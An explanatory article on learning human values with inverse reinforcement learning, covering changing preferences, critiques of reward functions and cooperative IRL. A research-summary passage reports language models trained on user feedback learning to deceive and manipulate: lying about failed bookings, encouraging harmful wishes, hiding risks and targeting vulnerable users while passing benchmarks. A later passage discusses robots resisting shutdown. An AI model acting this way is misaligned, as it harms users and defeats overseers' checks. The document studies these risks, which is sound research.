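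Bob's later happiness with what he sees would justify this result only if 100 for the later Bob outweighs −100 for the earlier one, and behaviour can't show that it does. If we subtract 200 from both of the conspiracy theorist's rewards, he still prefers the content by the same amount, so IRL could not tell the two versions apart. But showing the content at every step would now earn $-100H$, so a system using the real-time objective would leave Bob alone. The system's decision therefore depends on an added constant that can't be inferred from Bob's choices.

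Another difficulty is that Bob could exaggerate the numbers when asked for them. With his natural views, he could report a much larger loss to protect himself, but as a conspiracy theorist he could report a much larger gain.

The real-time objective can favour influencing a person even when inaction scores higher under every one of their reward functions. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person assigns a reward of 5 to inaction and 0 to influence before being influenced, and 25 and 20 afterwards, so inaction is better by 5 under both reward functions. But over three steps, inaction earns 15 in total, while influencing the person twice and then doing nothing earns $0 + 20 + 25 = 45$.

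### Keeping the first preference

An alternative is to judge everything by the reward function the person had at the start, $R_{\theta_0}$. A developer who learns a reward function once and then trains a system to maximise it has roughly this initial-reward objective. Carroll and colleagues classify IRL as having this objective too, provided that giving demonstrations doesn't change the demonstrator.

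If Bob starts with his natural views, the system does not influence him. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learned his reward function, the system shows him conspiracy content indefinitely. If he later came to doubt the theories by chance, it would lead him back to them. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his reward function may not help, because by then he may ask for more conspiracy content. A therapy chatbot could likewise reinforce unhealthy thinking that its user endorsed at the start and would otherwise have come to question.

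The initial-reward objective can also lead a system to change the person. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An assistant that maximises his initial reward will motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet, he dislikes it, and under his new reward function he loses 10 at every step. The assistant keeps encouraging him because his original reward function still rewards being a poet.

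The example is adapted from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which the philosopher Derek Parfit asked how changes in a person affect what it is rational for them to do. Parfit doubted that anyone could judge a life except from the standpoint of a particular time. Luper writes in *Past Desires and the Dead* that Parfit also held that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about, though Luper has doubts about his argument. If Parfit was right, the assistant should stop encouraging Derek once his ambition has gone. It would still have to decide whether to start encouraging him while he cares about poetry and only his later self would object.

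### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a system could have when a person's reward function changes. Several use an inaction policy as a baseline, which means they consider how the person would have changed if the system had done nothing. The table shows what each objective leads to for Bob over at least three steps, for Derek, and for a news reader over one or two steps. Bob starts with his natural views. The reader enjoys clickbait at first, but it makes them lose trust in the recommendations.

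| Objective | Reward function that judges each step | Shows Bob conspiracy content? | Pushes Derek into poetry? | Serves clickbait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The present one | Yes | No | At the last step |
| Final | The one at the end | Yes | Yes, until the last step | No |
| Initial | The one at the start | No | Yes | Yes |
| Natural shifts | The one the person would have had without the system | No | Yes | Yes |
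| Constrained real-time | The present one, but the system may not alter how the person changes | No | No | No |
| Myopic | The present one, ignoring all later steps | No | Yes | Yes |
| Privileged | One that the designer chooses | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every one the person could have | No | No | No |

The case for the final-reward objective is that people often judge best in hindsight, but the system can influence the preferences they judge by. Even with a single step, showing Bob the content scores 100 by the views he ends up with, while doing nothing scores 10. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles the usual way of training language models on human comparisons. People compare answers after reading them, so they may prefer an answer because it flatters them or hides information from them.

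The natural shifts approach avoids lock-in by allowing for preference changes that would have happened anyway. It gives no credit for helping someone change for the better in a way they would not have managed alone. It also fails to protect Derek, whose ambition would have lasted without the assistant.

The constrained real-time objective rules out any influence. That makes it a poor fit for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change people. In most of the examples, the system can only do nothing under this objective.

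A myopic system can't carry out a long plan to change someone, but it may change them in a single step, as with clickbait. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. In 2016, YouTube picked one video at a time, but it chose each by how long it predicted the user would keep watching during the whole session, including later videos. Carroll and colleagues argue that repeatedly deploying and retraining such a system makes it approach the best long-term policy, if its predictions become accurate enough.

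To privilege one reward, the designer must decide which version of the person is right. One option is to use what the person would want if fully informed. Carroll and colleagues also place in this category the method that Evans and colleagues used to look for a preference for the café in someone who bought doughnuts. If the designer privileges Derek's ambition, Derek still becomes a poet who hates poetry.

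Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD themselves. They call a policy $\pi$ unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name) if every reward function the person could have rates it at least as highly as inaction:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t R_\theta\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{inaction}}\left[\sum_t R_\theta\right] \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

Among these policies, the system picks one that can't be made better for any reward function without being made worse for another. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would be glad to have chosen either career after entering it, but all of Taylor's reward functions rank staying undecided last. The system may therefore encourage either career. It doesn't have to compare the size of one self's gain with another's, so the unknown constant that decided Bob's case doesn't matter.

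The condition is close to one that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed for nudges, the small interventions that governments and companies use to steer people's choices. Pettigrew would have people approve of a nudge both before and after it, because the nudge itself may have produced the later approval. But requiring agreement gives each self a veto. Under his natural views, Bob ranks inaction above everything else, so ParetoUD allows only inaction.

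Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either permit unwanted influence or are often too cautious to be useful. Their small invented examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. They say that a straightforward solution may not exist, but they don't prove that no other objective could do better.

### Adding the state of mind to the state

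As with the commuter's changing taste, a modeller could make Bob's reward function look fixed by including $\theta$ in the state. The new reward function would still need a single number for showing conspiracy content to Bob when he is a conspiracy theorist, and including $\theta$ gives the modeller no basis for choosing it. If the modeller enters 100, as Bob would say at that point, the system has the real-time objective, and if the modeller enters −100, as Bob would have said before, it has a privileged reward.

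Carroll and colleagues prove that any rule for scoring a whole history of states, actions and preferences can be written as a fixed reward function if the state records that history, but the modeller still has to choose the rule.

They also argue that the numbers alone may not determine which preferences the system should serve. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise, which would give her energy. When tired, she gives 10 to being left alone and −100 to a nudge. When energised, she gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to a nudge, and wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired. Bob's case has the same numbers and transitions.

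Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but would want the trainer to nudge Diana. No objective that depends only on the transitions and rewards can do both. The real-time objective influences both of them, and ParetoUD leaves both alone.

A fuller description could separate the two cases, for instance by recording whether the content is true or by letting people rate the change itself. Carroll and colleagues accept this but doubt that designers could foresee and record everything relevant on a social network, where almost any choice of content may influence someone's hobbies or politics.

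### Helping people without a theory

Carroll and colleagues say they are cautiously optimistic despite these results. People generally help one another in ways they find acceptable, although nobody has a complete theory of how to help someone whose preferences change. Similarly, countries hold elections even though theorists have proved that no voting rule can have every property people want. A machine might also make acceptable trade-offs without maximising the right formula.

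This is a good reason not to give up, but it doesn't show how to train such a machine. A friend who persuades Diana to go for a run usually knows her well and can tell if the advice was unwelcome. A recommender may have little evidence beyond her clicks, the kind of evidence that led to the trouble with Bob.

Users can steer a system towards their real interests to some extent. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models someone whose impulsive choices don't match their real interests and who tries to teach an engagement-maximising recommender what they want. They may have to pass up something tempting now to get better recommendations later. In this model, the strategy works only if the user plans far enough ahead. It is easier if the user can signal their preferences in a way that takes some effort but doesn't require leaving the service. This result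 is theoretical, and a user whose interests the system has already changed might teach it the new ones.

### Language models trained on simulated feedback

A developer might train a system to influence people without intending to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this by training a language model to earn a thumbs up from users simulated by other language models. The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training and behaved well in most of the conversations before the experiment. Each round of training used ratings from conversations with the latest version of the model. The test covered about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds.

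| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Supporting a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or question whether the user should travel |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience if the user went ahead | To leave out the risks |
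| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The advice conversations are closest to Bob's case, because the model's first answer affects what the user does, which affects later ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the set-up is unrealistic.

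Another experiment with therapy-style conversations used a more plausible mix of users, in which only 2 percent rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving the other 98 percent appropriate answers. The descriptions suggested that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result did not depend on that clue. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, this model scored the same as before training.

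The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up 75 percent of it. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from making them, which is harder to detect.

The experiment gives good evidence that training can find and exploit weaknesses in feedback, but Williams and colleagues built those weaknesses into the simulated users. They argue that the simulation needs to be realistic for only a small minority of users, because the model can target that minority. The experiment also didn't measure lasting changes in users' preferences, since the conversations had only one or two rounds. Training over up to ten rounds was too unstable to show whether longer horizons make influence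 worse.

Two earlier studies, from 2022 and 2023, also found incentives to influence users in recommender systems. The 2022 study, by Carroll and colleagues, used simulated users too. In a study with real people, Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training on human feedback led language models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding answers. That study showed an effect on what people believed about the answers, not on what they wanted.

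### Experiments with people

Experiments with real users show that feeds and chatbots can affect people, including their later choices. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing the flow of posts altered the emotions they expressed. In a randomised study before the 2018 American election, people who lost access to Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. In a DR-MDP, emotions and political views are part of a person's cognitive state, but neither study directly measured what people wanted from their feeds.

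*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports two experiments in which sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. Participants chose straight after the conversation, so the effect might not have lasted. The researchers therefore ran a month-long study with OpenAI, randomly assigning people to daily conversations about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked.

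Some people may become more willing to talk to an AI only because they discover that it helps them, without any change in their reward function.

Other studies vary how the AI behaves. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment with 20 daily sessions. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity, at different strengths, to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user, and measured how people's preferences developed. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the effect in its title, based on research that included 12 sessions over three weeks. *Tailored to you* (2026), a five-day randomised trial of personalised models with 992 participants and 4,960 conversations, examines how much people disclose and how their attitudes to advice from AI and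 from humans change.

*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), a study with 1,000 participants, found that people judged assistants more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when the assistants shared their opinions. A matching personality had little or no such benefit. If people also rate agreeable assistants more highly, training on those ratings would favour agreement and so make the assistant more persuasive.

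In the opinion and relationship studies, the researchers set the model's behaviour themselves, so the experiments can show that an assistant influences people, but not that training on their feedback would lead it to do so. A direct test would train a model on real people's ratings over many rounds and measure what those people wanted before and after. Williams and colleagues considered repeated training with real users too costly, and possibly unethical given the harms they were investigating.

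## Is a reward function the right form for human values?

Even if someone's preferences never changed, and an observer had unlimited data and a perfect model of their mistakes, a reward function might be a poor description of what they value. It gives every outcome a number, so any two outcomes can be compared. It also scores each step using only the information in the state description. Critics have objected to both features, and to the assumption that people act the same way whether or not a machine is learning from them.

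### Options that a person can't rank

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may not prefer either. A reward function can represent this only by giving both options the same number, so a free flight that adds just 0.01 to the reward for moving should make her move. If she is still torn after being offered the flight, she doesn't value the two options equally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, and cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people have them.

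Separate scores can represent the gap. Suppose staying scores 8 for freedom and 2 for security, moving scores 1 and 9, and one option beats another only if it is better on one score and no worse on the other. Then neither option beats the other, even when the free flight raises the 9 to 9.01. A weighted sum would rank the options or make them exactly equal, whatever the weights. If she stays, an IRL algorithm that fits a weighted sum will infer that freedom has at least half the weight, although she may have stayed only because she had to choose something.

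Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons. People judge options by concepts such as honesty or beauty, weigh these judgements against each other where they can, and then choose. A reward function records the result of the weighing but not the reasons for it, so it may be a poor guide in a new situation. The usual reply is to make each concept a feature of the reward. That worked for the commuter's lateness, but helpfulness is harder, because judging whether an action helped someone requires working out what they were trying to do. A neural network might learn to do this, but it would still output a single number.

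Defenders of a single number argue that an agent without one makes self-defeating choices. *AI Alignment*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a player who pays a penny to change a switch and another penny to change it back. According to the talk, agents that avoid such choices behave as if they had a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. The emigrant seems open to the same trap. She has no preference between staying and moving, so she might agree to swap her place at home for one abroad. If she also has no preference between moving and staying with £100 less, she might then pay £100 to reverse the swap, and end up where she started but £100 poorer.

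Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, citing 2023 work by Thornley and by Petersen, that she can escape the trap by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. She turned down staying with all her money, so she refuses to stay with £100 less, and she never has to rank the two countries. This is a good answer to the claim that rational agents must rank everything, though it doesn't show that people follow the rule.

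The critique does not apply to many uses of IRL. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one value against another. They worry more about a general assistant that serves someone in many parts of life. Like the music service rewarded for high ratings, it would have an incentive to steer its user towards requests that are easy to satisfy. The assistant would lose this incentive if it treated outcomes under different requests as incomparable, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is unclear how to build such an assistant at scale.

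### Norms for a role

Their alternative is to align each AI system with norms for its role, which the people it affects would negotiate. A good assistant would admit that it is unsure what the user wants, and would help with a hard choice without pretending to know the best answer. It would put the user's deeper values ahead of a passing request that conflicts with them, and might refuse to harm other people.

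Developers already do something similar when they train language models on human comparisons. They usually ask people which answer is more helpful or less harmful, so the choices are evidence about a standard rather than about what those people want for themselves. The developers still fit a reward model to these choices. For a narrow role, then, the dispute is more about what a reward function's numbers should represent than about whether to use one.

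Adding up users' preferences and negotiating a standard can lead to different decisions when a system affects people who don't use it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users say they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted stories. Adding up their preferences favours building it, but a negotiated standard might give copyright holders a veto.

The affected people may not agree on norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that a system could follow norms that people would hypothetically agree on, and that where a system has little effect on others, each group can have its own. For systems that could seriously harm others, they hope that people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards. They also expect people to agree on norms more easily than on how to rank every outcome for everyone.

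*Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human aspirations instead of human flaws, accepts their criticism of preferences but not their remedy. A fair negotiation may endorse harmful values if the negotiators hold them. The paper proposes a floor, a set of properties that no system may violate, even though this rules out many preferences people have. Above the floor, people could still disagree. But someone has to set the floor, and people whose values it excludes are unlikely to accept it.

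Norms also change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) treats preferences as only proxies for values, and objects that current training methods fix their target when developers collect the data. A negotiated standard would have the same weakness unless people could renegotiate it. *Constructive Alignment* adds that people hold preferences at several levels and over different periods, so a snapshot may miss their longer-term commitments.

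### Rules and law

If norms are the target, it matters whether a reward function can express them. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that creating a utility function for an entire body of law would be very difficult, and that a literal version would work badly because lawmakers rely on people with shared background values to interpret the law case by case. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, summarise this as the stronger claim that utility functions alone can't reproduce "a body of law".

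This is an argument against writing the function by hand, and Russell and colleagues used it to motivate methods such as IRL that learn values. It doesn't show that no such function exists. If courts would reach a definite verdict on every possible course of events, a function could give −1 to each one they would condemn and 0 to the rest. But nobody could write this function without predicting the verdicts.

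Arnold and colleagues have a stronger argument of their own, about norms that depend on the past. Suppose the commuter shares a car with a neighbour, and whoever was the passenger yesterday drives today. If the state doesn't include who drove yesterday, the reward has one number for driving and one for being a passenger. If one number is higher, the best plan is to choose that option every day. If they are equal, every plan is equally good, including never driving, so no pair of numbers makes taking turns better than every other plan. Arnold and colleagues prove the same point for an agent that keeps returning to a state where the right action depends on where it came from.

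Adding yesterday's driver to the state solves the problem. If the commuter takes the correct turn on 95 of the 100 mornings, the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ gives the correct turn a reward $\ln(95/5) \approx 2.9$ higher than the wrong one. But each rule may require the state to record a different fact about the past. Ten yes-or-no facts create 1,024 versions of every state, so a map with 1,000 road segments would have about a million states. To cover every conceivable norm, the state would have to include the whole history, and then, as when it included the date, no state would ever recur.

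Arnold and colleagues accept that a designer could store only the facts that matter morally, but point out that IRL doesn't identify those facts. They propose writing norms in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen and when. The agent then maximises reward only among the actions that best satisfy the norms. An observer could also learn norms from behaviour by looking for a finite automaton, a simple machine with just enough memory to check whether someone is following a rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention reward machines, a related formalism that can express preferences that extend over time. The need for memory is therefore a reason to enrich the reward function, but not necessarily to abandon it.

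An agent that treats a rule as a constraint also won't break it when doing so would earn more reward. In an example from Arnold and colleagues, a shopper can buy a trinket worth 60 for 30, or steal it and lose 100 if caught. Buying earns 30 and stealing earns 60 minus 100 times the chance of being caught, so a reward maximiser steals if that chance is below 30 percent. An IRL algorithm that learns from such shoppers will learn to steal too. A reward function could forbid theft in practice by subtracting 1,000 for it whether or not anyone notices. But if a shopper never steals, her behaviour doesn't show whether she considers theft wrong or merely too risky.

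### How much a reward function can express

In reinforcement learning, the reward hypothesis is the claim that all goals amount to maximising an expected total of rewards. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) examines rewards that can't depend on earlier events unless the state records them. It proves that such rewards can't express some tasks in some environments. It also gives efficient algorithms that check whether such a reward can express a given task and construct one if it can.

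*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) starts instead from preferences over whole histories and sets out the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold. Promises and turn-taking are not an obstacle if the reward can depend on the history. The emigrant's dilemma is still an obstacle because, as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, a reward function can encode a goal only if the goal makes every pair of outcomes comparable.

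Allowing rewards to depend on whole histories also makes inference harder. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, it permits a function that assigns a reward of 1 only to what the person did, which predicts no better than a separate reward for each of the commuter's mornings. The defence from expressiveness is right that a suitable function often exists, but an observer who allows every such function is even less likely to find the right one.

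### Shared concepts

The state may also describe the world in terms that the person wasn't using. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes Alice, who wants coffee and strongly prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she thinks of every building as an obstacle, she will go to the restaurant. An observer who knows the building is unlocked and assumes that she does too will conclude that she prefers fast food.

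Rane and colleagues call the simplified picture that someone plans with a construal. In their model it is a second set of transition probabilities, $\tilde\tau$, and the observer infers it together with the reward:

$$P(R, \tilde\tau \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{data} \mid R, \tilde\tau)\,P(R, \tilde\tau).$$

One experiment used three grids, each with a pink goal and a yellow one, where some of the blocks had gaps a person could walk through. In the hardest case, the person preferred pink but didn't notice the gaps. Pink therefore seemed out of reach in two of the grids, so the person went to yellow in those two and to pink in the third.

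To compare the two methods in a simplified calculation, suppose people go to the wrong goal 10 percent of the time. If the observer assumes that the person noticed the gaps, a preference for pink requires two mistakes and has a likelihood of $0.9 \times 0.1^2 = 0.009$. A preference for yellow requires only one and has a likelihood of $0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.081$, so yellow is nine times as likely. If the observer also considers that the person may have missed the gaps, a preference for pink can explain all three trips without a mistake, with a likelihood of $0.9^3 = 0.729$. With equal prior probabilities for the four combinations of preference and construal, the probability that the person prefers pink rises from 10 percent to 82 percent.

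In the researchers' simulations, the standard method gave the wrong answer in this case with high confidence, while the joint method gave the right one. The researchers showed the same routes to 100 people and asked which goal each walker preferred. In the hard case 70 percent answered correctly, compared with 98 or 99 percent in the other three. Participants' answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the standard method's, but each correlation is based on only four cases. The instructions told participants that walkers might miss the gaps and would always choose their favourite goal if they thought they could reach it. The experiment therefore shows that people can use this information, but not that they would think of it themselves.

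Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much performance an observer can lose by ignoring construals:

$$\frac{\gamma\,\max|R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}\left\lVert\tau(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde\tau(\cdot \mid s,a)\right\rVert_1.$$

If someone thinks an open door is locked, the last term is 2. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the formula limits the loss to 180. But the total discounted reward must lie between −10 and 10, so the loss can never exceed 20, and the formula gives no useful guarantee in this case.

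In this model, a missing concept has the same effect as a false belief about the environment. The remedy is again a better model of behaviour, but it works only if the observer knows what people might overlook. Rane and colleagues knew because they chose which concepts were missing, and they acknowledge that real settings have far more features. Language models might help, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that these models learn from human text roughly what many evaluative words mean.

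### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Even the right reward function is no help to a coffee drinker if the robot adopts it as its own and wants the coffee for itself. Cooperative IRL, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, avoids this by treating the person and the robot as two players who share one reward. Both try to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_\theta(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t)\right],$$

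where $a^H_t$ is the person's action and $a^R_t$ the robot's. Only the person knows the parameters $\theta$. If $\theta$ gives a reward for the person having coffee, the robot earns that reward by bringing it to them.

The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach. Ordinary IRL assumes that demonstrators act as they would if nobody were learning from them. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) summarises the original paper's theorem that acting this way is not in general the best strategy in the cooperative game.

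Suppose a commuter drives for one morning, and a self-driving car then drives for the next 100. She gives scenery a weight of 0.45 and saved time a weight of 0.55. The car starts by assigning equal probability to every way of splitting a total weight of 1 between the two. From the second morning, a new junction will improve the mixed route.

| Route | Scenery and time saved, first morning | Worth to her | Scenery and time saved, later mornings | Worth to her |
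|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenic | 2 and 0 | 0.9 | 2 and 0 | 0.9 |
| Fast | 0 and 2 | 1.1 | 0 and 2 | 1.1 |
| Mixed | 1 and 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 and 1.4 | 1.4 |

If she were driving only for herself, she would take the fast route on the first morning. The car would infer that her weight on scenery is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. At that average, the fast route is worth 1.5 and the mixed one 1.4, so the car would take the fast route every day. If she takes the mixed route instead, she loses 0.1 that morning but shows the car that speed and scenery both matter to her. The car then takes the mixed route, and she gains 0.3 on each of the next 100 mornings.

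Finding such strategies takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to consider what the person would do under every possible $\theta$. With three actions and ten possible values of $\theta$, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ ways for the person to choose an action for each value. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the person knows $\theta$ to reduce the complexity exponentially. In its solutions to larger problems, the simulated people taught the robots, which interpreted the people's actions as teaching and earned more reward for them.

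The method still needs a correct model of the person. In the example, a perfect teacher would take the fast route on the first morning only if she gave scenery a weight below about 0.3. If the commuter took that route simply to get to work, a car that expected teaching would still draw this conclusion, and its estimate would be further from her true weight than that of a car that didn't expect teaching. Malik and colleagues relaxed the assumption that the person is rational, but the robot still has to know how the person chooses.

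### When a system has reason to ask

The strongest argument for cooperative IRL is that a machine that doesn't know the reward can benefit from asking. Suppose a car is considering a detour that its passenger would value at 10 with probability $p$ and at −10 otherwise. Taking the detour without asking is worth $10(2p-1)$ on average. If the passenger gives the wrong answer with probability $q$, asking is worth

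$$10\left(p(1-q) - (1-p)q\right) = 10(p-q).$$

When $p$ is 0.7, taking the detour is worth 4, while asking a passenger who never makes mistakes is worth 7. Asking is better whenever $q$ is below $1-p$, that is, when the passenger is less likely to be wrong than the car. At $p = 0.7$, asking is better if the passenger is wrong less than 30 percent of the time, and at $p = 0.95$, the limit is 5 percent.

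Hadfield-Menell described similar results about letting a person switch off a robot in Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018). A robot that is uncertain about its objective and believes the person is perfectly rational always lets them switch it off. Even slight irrationality can break this guarantee. As the robot learns more about what the person wants, it has less reason to defer to them. He warned that a robot that wrongly assumes people care about only a few things will become overconfident and disobey too often. It may be safer for the robot to underestimate people's rationality a little, although it then learns less from what they do.

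Asking also has a downside, which the calculation leaves out. Hadfield-Menell's example was Clippy, Microsoft's paperclip assistant from the 1990s, which always went away when users declined its help but offered it so often that it became a joke.

Uncertainty about the reward function can also protect against a badly written one. In inverse reward design, a robot treats the reward function it receives as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. If the designer considered only three kinds of terrain and the robot encounters a fourth, it can recognise that the written reward may not apply there.

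Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that a good assistant should be uncertain about what people want. But being uncertain about which number is right helps less if no single number is right. An assistant unsure how the emigrant weighs freedom against security has good reason to ask her. But if the assistant can consider only weighted sums, and she says she prefers neither country, it will conclude that the two are exactly equal and recommend the one with the free flight.
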